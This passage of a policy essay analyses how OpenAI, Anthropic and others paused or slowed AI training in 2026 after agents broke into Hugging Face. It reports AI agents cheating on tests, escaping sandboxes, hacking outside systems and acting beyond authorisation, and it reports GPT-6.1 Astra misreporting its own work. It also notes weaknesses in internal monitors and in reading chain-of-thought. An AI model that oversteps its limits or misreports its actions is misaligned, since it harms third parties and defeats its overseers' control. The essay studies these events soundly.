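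Investors can also press managers to say less. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a report by The Information that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. This evidence is thin and comes from unnamed people, and Amodei has kept issuing warnings. The prospectus has 93 pages on risks, including catastrophic ones, but Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

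Anthropic's prospectus also gives investors a selfish reason to want every AI developer to be careful. The company warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). American utilities had the same fear after Three Mile Island, which led them to inspect one another's plants.

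The belief that a rival would continue anyway affects all these groups, and officials too, especially when the rival is Chinese. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, Axios reported. Developers have written this belief into their policies, which is very strong evidence that they hold it. The belief also makes every other incentive easier to act on. For example, a manager who wants to protect revenue can sincerely conclude that stopping would do no good.

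### Does stopping alone give up influence for nothing?

Anthropic's best defence is that the total risk from all developers is what matters. It argues that if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world could then end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

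That claim holds only if the other developers would move about as fast without the one that stopped. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so a leader's pause should slow the field at least a little. He also argues that rivals copy Anthropic's responsible practices, partly because recruits tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic. If Anthropic has that much influence, some rivals might copy a pause too. A defender of the claim could reply that copying a safeguard demands much less of a rival than copying a pause. That is plausible, but it would mean that this "Race to the Top" spreads mainly the less demanding kinds of safety.

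Anthropic's argument is also much stronger for misuse than for accidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Someone who wants help building a weapon needs only one poorly protected model, so a second adds fairly little risk. But if the danger is that a developer loses control of its own model, each new model adds to the risk. Two models that each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster would together have a chance of almost 10%, and stopping one would cut that to 5%.

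The case for weakening the promises also depends on the developer losing a lot of influence by stopping. Under its 2023 plan, Anthropic would have kept selling its existing models during a pause, and OpenAI returned to the front of the field within weeks of its pause in the summer of 2026. A developer therefore seems to lose little influence in a short halt, though it might lose nearly all of it in an open-ended one. Anthropic's 2023 promise could have required an open-ended halt if a safeguard proved impossible for one company to build.

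Finally, the developer has to be safer than the rivals that would take its place, and use its position to reduce the danger by more than it adds. Critics dispute that Anthropic meets this condition. According to Nolan, several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, some arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the company's research and lobbying outweigh the danger it adds, and its managers have a strong incentive to believe that they do.

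Amodei's latest proposal roughly indicates how much restraint Anthropic will accept alone. He wants every developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself, about a sixth to a quarter as long. It evidently thinks some unilateral restraint is practical and worthwhile. The defence therefore justifies dropping a promise to pause for as long as necessary, but not every duty to pause. Anthropic could have promised to pause for a few weeks after any serious incident, whatever its rivals did.

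## OpenAI's pauses and its rivals' releases after the July 2026 break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused for a few weeks after a serious incident, though neither had promised to do so. OpenAI has since published enough dates and figures to work out roughly what it stopped, what it lost by stopping, and what its rivals released in the meantime.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. While looking for answers to the test, agents running on those models left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had noticed in late May that an agent was reaching the internet without permission.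 In early July, the company repaired a system the agents had been misusing and restarted the tests without understanding how far the problem went. The break-in began within days. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### What OpenAI stopped

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that its models used to run code during training. It also stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters (large groups of linked computers) wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored code execution with tighter restrictions, then decided case by case which work could resume.

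OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the developer adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well. Pausing this training was sensible because OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a reinforcement learning run that helped produce the research model.

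OpenAI would not tell Reuters when the two-week pause began, but its later *Research acceleration* (2026) places the pause among the restrictions that started on 20 July and treats the period after 6 August separately. If the pause began on 20 July, it ended around 3 August. It was therefore probably over when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, although ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described it as still to come.

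OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August, so the hold lasted at most 39 days. The larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, the model it was about to release, so any delay would affect only later products.

During the pause, OpenAI continued much of its other work, including smaller training runs. It stressed in an August newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

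### Two reasons to slow down

OpenAI had a second reason for caution by August. On the evening of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is critical if, for example, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the next day. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and slowed the model's release.

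The dates separate the effects of the break-in from those of the finding fairly well. The shutdown of 20 July and the two-week pause came before the finding, so the break-in is the obvious explanation for them. The restrictions on Astra came after it, and OpenAI's framework already required a halt at that level, so the company would probably have imposed something like them even if its agents had never broken into Hugging Face. The hold on the largest run is harder to attribute because it lasted through both periods, and OpenAI cited both developments, along with rapid progress in its research.

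According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the break-in had made them more urgent. The denial is at least half right, even though a company might want to play down the influence of an embarrassing accident.

Employees may also have influenced the decision. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to the staff petition that followed the break-in. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several who had already left, including the head of safety systems. Frontier developers compete for researchers as well as customers, so competition could have been a reason to pause here.

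Competition may also have contributed to the break-in. Reuters had reported that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and at high speed, producing more data than employees could keep up with. The company might still have missed the agents at a slower pace, since one team saw warning signs in May and nobody acted on them in time.

### Where the computing power went

Halting one project does not necessarily slow a lab, because the lab can use the same computers for something else. OpenAI published unusually direct evidence of this in September. In the week after it restricted Astra, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount it used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about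 2%.

The shutdown of 20 July had a much larger effect. It removed a service that this kind of training relied on, so researchers could not switch to another model. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply until they had rebuilt their work under the new rules. Even then, much of what OpenAI ran on Astra-class models up to 6 August tested the safety improvements.

Computing power is only an input, and researchers who had to switch to older models may have learned less from it. But another of OpenAI's measures also shows little sign of a slowdown. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. That average would exclude any researcher whose work had stopped completely, and OpenAI's supply of computers had also grown, so the figure doesn't show that the restrictions were harmless. Still, it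 would be surprising if they had brought research close to a standstill.

OpenAI did not say how much all this cost in total. It reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" and said it had moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Experts consulted by Fortune estimated that the computing power used to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size.

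OpenAI's new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by whatever it monitors. A laboratory with a fixed number of computers that monitored everything it ran would have about a sixth less computing power for the work itself. OpenAI's loss is smaller because in August it required the system only for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools, and for all other use of Astra with tools. But unlike a two-week pause, the loss continues for as long as the requirement does.

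### Astra's release

OpenAI decided on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra met the critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company began releasing Astra two days later, 27 days after announcing that it might meet that threshold. Fried reported that selected organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers due to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

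Those abilities caused the delay, but they were also part of what OpenAI had to sell. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of AI for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. The finding of 7 August slowed Astra for a few weeks, but it also gave security teams a strong reason to want the model because it showed how powerful Astra was.

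OpenAI had evidence that it had improved the behaviour behind the break-in. It built simulated tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that its agents had tried to cheat on. Without the protections customers get, GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI attributed Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, some of which affected the earliest stage of training, so the pause may have contributed only a little. The tests were also modelled on the break-in, which makes them a limited guide to future accidents.

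### The second pause

In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the training run and, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable systems.

OpenAI announced this pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) connected the two. In a later statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI instead blamed the research model's escape and said training had resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause must therefore have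 started around 20 September, five days before OpenAI announced it. The public learned only on 23 October that it had ended.

OpenAI spent part of those 11 days having teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software it used, escaped their sandboxes (isolated test environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before resuming. It had better grounds for restarting than BOAC, which had put the Comet back into service after its engineers ran out of possible causes to investigate, but it still relied on its own judgement. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026),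 OpenAI told both groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The second escape reflects poorly on the first pause. OpenAI had also attacked its own research systems during that pause, yet another model got out about three weeks after the largest run restarted. The second incident was much smaller, and OpenAI said it had contained it. Still, the company had spent the summer repairing this kind of weakness, and it said publicly in September that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

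OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the same week as its second pause, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

### The cancelled model

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was less likely than its predecessor to leave a task unfinished, but it was less reliable in reporting what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, 2026).

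This is the clearest case of restraint in the sequence. It was a prototype failure, since customers never had the model. The day before Gangwar's report, OpenAI cancelled a planned release rather than putting the model out with restrictions and repairing it later, as Microsoft had done with Sydney. The decision also came shortly before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome.

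However, OpenAI's commercial interests largely aligned with public safety in this case. Businesses that let an agent work unsupervised don't want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did. More than half of OpenAI's revenue came from businesses, so a model with these faults could have driven customers away. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will withdraw a model that might harm its users. It is weaker evidence of how the company would respond to a danger mainly to people who don't use its models.

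OpenAI also kept the underlying model and planned to continue refining it. In November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the work on GPT-6.1 may well have gone into that release, in which case the cancellation only delayed OpenAI's improvements by several weeks.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's response is easy to misread because it did not disclose its own pause until early September. On 14 August, the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. When OpenAI announced its slowdown four days later, Axios described OpenAI as the first of the two to back down. Anthropic later disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government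 body.

Anthropic did not give exact dates for the pause. If it began soon after the incidents, the company was still pausing, or had only just finished, when it said in mid-August that it didn't need to pause. The two statements are compatible if it paused until the safeguards were ready. But for part of the summer, the two leading developers may each have been holding back training while the public, and possibly the other company, believed training was continuing. Even in an assurance game, a pause can't reassure a rival that doesn't know about it.

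Anthropic paused in response to its own incidents, so its pause is not good evidence that one developer's accident restrains another. However, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to reinforcement learning as a source of the problem. The two companies seem to have recognised a common flaw. Anthropic had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the break-in, so some of its extra caution had an earlier cause.

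Meta and Google had incidents too. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system during testing. Meta attributed the model's internet access to a mistake by an outside testing company, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, The Indian Express reported that month in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading laboratories that had revealed a training pause by 2 September.

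The way these models reached the internet may have made it easier for other developers to keep releasing their own. ABC News noted in August that, of the cases disclosed by then, only OpenAI's model had escaped a closed test. In the others, someone had given the model internet access, deliberately or by accident. A company can quickly fix a misconfigured connection and conclude that its model is fine, but that fix does not stop the model from choosing targets it has no permission to attack.

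The table combines the announcements described above with the companies' major release dates. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, was testing Google's Gemini 4 models by late October, and Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | | Releases a safer version of Mythos | |
| Early July | Releases GPT-5.6 | | |
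| 20–31 July | Shuts down code service for training; starts two-week pause | Incidents reported; pauses some training for several weeks, exact dates undisclosed | |
| Early August | Two-week pause ends; restricts Astra on 7 August | | Meta discloses an incident |
| 14–18 August | Announces the two-week pause | Says it need not pause if it follows its safeguards | |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest run | | |
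| Week of 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra | Reveals its pause; announces update to leading model | Both announce updates to leading models |
| Rest of September | Starts second pause about 20 September; releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna; cancels GPT-6.1 | Releases a new Opus model | Google's incident becomes public during the month |
| October | Resumes training on 1 October | | Google's Gemini 4 models available by late October |
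| November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; on 30 November announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next models | |

### Time between releases

OpenAI's releases did not become much less frequent after July 2026. In Epoch AI's list of models, GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 followed 98 days later, and GPT-5.2 came 28 days after that, an average gap of about two months. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra came out just under two months after GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.2 followed two to three months after Astra. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 in October as planned, it would have followed Astra by four to eight weeks. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is therefore the only event that clearly lengthened a gap between releases.

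Anthropic's earlier pace was similar. From Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.5 that November, it released its leading models an average of about 62 days apart. In 2026 it released a version of Mythos in June, an update to its leading model in early September, another Opus later that month, and Fable 5.2 in November. The summer gap was a little longer than usual and the autumn gaps were shorter, but there are too few intervals to show a trend.

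Counting releases across companies gives a clearer picture of an incident's effect, and comparing the same months in successive years accounts for the industry's habit of releasing models in the autumn. Between September and November 2025, the main releases from these companies on Epoch's list were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, with none from Meta. In the same three months of 2026, there were at least eight releases or announced updates, including at least one from each of the four companies in the first week of September.

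The second count is less strict than the first, because some of the updates may have been small. But it would have to be wrong by half to suggest a slowdown. AI development was already speeding up, so the count cannot rule out that, without the summer's incidents, there would have been ten releases or each would have been a bigger improvement.

OpenAI did not obviously lose its place either. It claimed the lead with Astra in September. In October, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index of model capabilities (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*), and in November it ranked an OpenAI model second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). The lead was changing every month or two, and the longest pause lasted about that long.

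### Customers, revenue and investment

OpenAI's business was growing quickly when it announced its first pause. It had more than two million business customers in August, and sales to businesses had just overtaken sales to consumers. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, even though that quarter included the break-in and most of the two pauses. The Next Web reported this in November, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

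Growth then seems to have stalled. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is what it would earn in a year at its current rate, was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI disputed this, saying it was growing rapidly. In September, many news outlets had reported a figure of $70 billion, but that number counted partners' sales in full, according to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026). The difference between the September and November figures therefore doesn't show a fall in revenue.

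The timing of the pauses doesn't fit OpenAI's flat sales in the autumn very well. OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout, and a pause in training can reduce sales only later, if it delays a new model. The first pause did not prevent the release of Astra in September. The lack of GPT-6.1 in October is a more plausible cause, since customers might have bought more if they had had a new model. But Google and Anthropic also released strong models that autumn, and OpenAI faced lawsuits and months of news about its agents breaking into other organisations' systems. Any of these could have put off customers even if OpenAI had never paused.

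Anthropic's slower third quarter adds to the doubt. If it was partly because Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, then OpenAI was attracting some of its rival's customers in the same quarter that it stopped training twice. Measuring the pauses' effect on OpenAI's business would require records of which customers left, when, and what they bought instead, which only the companies have.

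Investment shows even less sign of restraint. In the newsletter that explained its August slowdown, OpenAI announced that it had joined a project in southern Ohio to build about eight gigawatts of AI infrastructure. Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Projects on this scale take years, so a pause of a few weeks would hardly have changed them. But they do show that OpenAI expected to use far more computing power and regarded the slowdown as temporary.

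### How long the break-in could have delayed anything

OpenAI never said when it had originally planned to release Astra. On 20 July the company traced the break-in to its own tests, and it released Astra 45 days later, so the incident cannot have delayed the model by more than about six weeks. The delay was probably much shorter, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only in July and is unlikely to have planned to replace it immediately. The finding of 7 August also caused some of the delay.

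If Astra was better than any other available model, its weeks-long delay also postponed the public's access to the most capable model. If Anthropic or Google could have released something as good in August, the delay mainly gave them a chance to release first. They do not seem to have taken it, since their updates came out in the same week as Astra. The hold on OpenAI's largest training run could have a longer effect, because that run was for later versions of the model.

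The pauses also all came at fairly convenient times. OpenAI stopped training in July within a few weeks of releasing GPT-5.6, and stopped again 17 days after releasing Astra. Anthropic announced its six-week delay in the same month as it released Fable 5.2. A developer with a new model on sale has less to lose by holding back the next one. The timing may be a coincidence, since a company that releases a model every two months always has a recent one. A better test of restraint would be a pause that delayed a finished and much-needed model while a rival was selling a better one. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 comes closest, but OpenAI released a replacement by the end of November.

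The available evidence does not include OpenAI's release plans as of 19 July, the day before it linked its agents to the break-in. Those plans would show how many weeks each model slipped and whether the company dropped anything altogether. GPT-6.1 is the only model whose intended release month became public, and only because OpenAI cancelled it. It is also hard to use another laboratory for comparison. Anthropic, Google and Meta all had incidents of their own within about two months, so the table includes no leading American developer that had no incident that summer.

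## Calls for a joint slowdown and the political response in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided on its own when to pause in the summer of 2026 and when to resume. Slowing the whole race would take an agreement among rivals or a government willing to compel them. Many people who worry about AI had long expected a frightening accident to lead to such an agreement or to government action.

### What people expected of a warning shot

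Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, kept hearing from her own side that "we just have to hope for warning shots". The idea is that AI will cause small disasters before a large one, and that a frightened public will then accept the restraint campaigners already want. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) argues that such disasters would usually cause confusion.

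Elmore imagines an AI that controls hospital equipment killing several thousand intensive-care patients. The news would come out one hospital at a time, with one blaming a power cut and another a faulty software update, and much of the public would have moved on before investigators found the real cause. She thinks an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. One commenter on the essay was less pessimistic, citing research that finds policy often changes in bursts after a shock. The commenter's example was the release of ChatGPT, which led to a burst of policymaking, though little of it lasted.

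People drew opposite lessons from Sydney, Bing's erratic chatbot of 2023. Some observers took its threats to users as an early sign of something dangerous, while Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, treated them as a bug to patch. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment reproduced under Elmore's essay, wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot by definition involves nothing terrible, so some people decide that disaster was close and others that the danger was exaggerated.

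Gwern adds that the first dangerous acts of a weak system will probably look incompetent, or even funny. Sydney could not carry out its threats, so people made jokes and songs about them. With each patch, people became more used to the strange replies, although Gwern thinks none of the patches fixed the underlying problem.

This argument shows that an event alone cannot determine how people interpret it, but it doesn't rule out that some events could persuade people. People can partly avoid the circularity by writing down in advance what they would do if a particular event occurred. Developers' safety frameworks were an attempt to do this, although a company following Anthropic's original framework could still have patched a chatbot that misbehaved like Bing's Sydney and carried on.

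Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, expect each side to cite a disaster as support for its own plan. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a terrorist who uses AI to create a disease. AI companies might respond that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the companies might say a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick.

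Their historical examples are mixed. Scientists could not rule out that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory, yet governments did not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks to do so, although the terrorists were based mainly in Afghanistan. If shocks work this way, their effect depends mostly on which plans are ready when they come and who is in a position to carry them out.

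### Anthropic's request in June

One plan for a slowdown was partly ready before the Hugging Face break-in. On 4 June 2026, about seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an account of how AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It acknowledged that the second figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people.

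Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing, but it did not ask anyone to stop. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said that a credible pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. They would also need to agree beforehand on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes.

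Anthropic pointed out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer that cheated on a slowdown could take the lead. It promised to research ways to verify a slowdown and to bring policymakers and other companies together to discuss them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments should decide the rules, not companies acting alone. The two companies disagreed about who should lead, and neither offered to slow down first.

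Some people doubted Anthropic's motives. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a research centre at China's Fudan University, pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for its share sale only days before. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), proposed instead that the laboratory with the best model should not use it for frontier research, but that everyone else should have access to it. Howard thought this would stop the frontier from advancing. That seems wrong, because someone else could use the model to build a better one, but the rule would at least stop the leader from pulling further ahead. Howard was arguing that Anthropic's conduct did not match its stated fears, and he did not want a slowdown himself.

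### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees' petition appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Its signatories asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not call for a slowdown or say when anyone should use those tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

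The letter's signatories were more notable than its request. They included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from that evening of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, including DeepMind. These were about 10%, 3% and 2% of their respective workforces, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent.

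The break-in probably did more to increase support for the petition than to inspire it. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote that recent events had shown alignment needed more resources than people had thought. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. But he also said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* says the text builds directly on Anthropic's request in June. Rival companies rarely agree on a statement like this within a week, so some of the work may well have begun before 21 July.

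Soares thought the signatories had softened their message. If experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it, and its engineers would not begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could offer. Mowshowitz replied that the statement had to be vague to get so many important signatures. He is probably right, but someone who wanted to stop the next day and someone who hoped never to stop could both sign it, so the number of signatures does not show how many employees would accept an actual slowdown.

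The 2023 pause letter called for an actual halt to training, but few of its signatories were in charge of that training. The 2026 calls came from people who could have stopped it, but they asked only for preparations.

### What Pachocki and Amodei asked for in September

On 6 September, three days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki went further, writing in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Scaling here means training models with ever more computing power.

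Jakub Pachocki expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. He wanted those standards to become compulsory and be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He also asked governments to make international coordination a top priority, and wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary.

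One of his reasons was that reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working, was becoming a less dependable way to find out whether it is misbehaving. OpenAI relies heavily on this method, but Pachocki reported that newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down and are better at controlling what they write. This argument could persuade a reader who had never heard of the break-in. He cites the break-in as an example of alignment training that only partly worked, because the agents avoided deceiving people but still broke into computers.

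In the same essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to remain at the frontier. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company said the same day that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki added that he did not think speeding up was the right choice for researchers as a group. His position could fit either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game in which he was waiting for others to slow down.

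Amodei published his first essay on pacing the following weekend. The Israeli newspaper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, reported that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported his call for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei presented his three-stage plan as a way to moderate progress without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. Protecting both makes the plan easier to support but limits how much slowing it allows.

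Five days later, Anthropic published measurements that it hoped other companies would copy. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development and taking part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). More than 30,000 agents were working at once on its main internal platform, and automatic monitors had blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions they examined. Outsiders would need figures like these to know whether a developer had slowed down, but publishing them does not commit a developer to slowing down.

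### The argument about China

The Trump administration's main objection was that China would carry on. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

The strength of this objection depends on how long the slowdown lasts. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that observers generally put the best open models, many of which are Chinese, three to six months behind the leading American ones. If the gap is four months and every American developer halves its pace, Chinese developers working at full speed would need about eight months to catch up, or four if the Americans stopped completely. A joint pause of six weeks would use up a good part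 of the American lead, whereas an open-ended one would give Chinese developers the lead.

The calculation may overstate the danger. Chinese companies have kept up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, so they would slow down too if the stronger models arrived later. Amodei wanted the government to crack down on distillation. But China's best unreleased models could be closer to the stronger models than its public ones are.

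Bessent also treated China's decision as already made, although a negotiation might change it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposed using Xi Jinping's September visit to the United States to negotiate a limit on how many gigawatts of data centres could be added. Self-improving AI would need much more computing power, so even a crude limit could delay it, and a data centre is harder to hide than a training run.

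The September talks do not appear to have produced any such limit. Business Standard reported that at the end of the month Trump was still rejecting a slowdown because the United States had to stay ahead of China. Slowing the industry would also risk a fall in share prices at home, according to Axios, because roughly 40% of the American stock market was by then tied to expectations about AI.

### Defence and open models

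Pachocki considered the need for defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much more capable models quickly, because other people's AI systems will attack computer networks and somebody has to find and repair the weaknesses first. Kahn calls this circular, because it makes more powerful AI the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. The problem is still real for any developer that expects attackers to obtain better models regardless of what it does. But the argument is much weaker against a joint slowdown, which would also hold back the attackers' models if it covered everyone. Defenders could also keep using existing models while developers paused the training of new ones.

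Hugging Face said that a closed model (one available only through its developer's service) had refused to help it investigate the break-in. It detected the intrusion with a Chinese open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. This is a good argument for giving defenders access to capable models, but it has little bearing on how quickly developers should release the next ones.

Axios reported on 20 July that the administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's disclosure, dozens of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google added their names later. On 27 July, Nvidia announced an alliance to develop open AI tools for cyberdefence.

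Anthropic signed neither. Amodei replied that he had never supported a ban, but that every model above a certain capability level, open or closed, should undergo government testing before release. The disagreement matters for a slowdown because developers cannot withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, and users can sometimes remove its safeguards. If developers kept releasing open models close to the frontier, limiting the leading closed ones would achieve less.

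The open-weight letter, Anthropic's reply and "Pacing the Frontier" all appeared within five days, according to Willison's chronology. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted almost exactly this. Supporters of open models concluded that defenders needed more openness, while Amodei concluded that governments should test models. Lawmakers who sponsored three state laws on frontier AI called the incidents "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Each had held a similar view before July.

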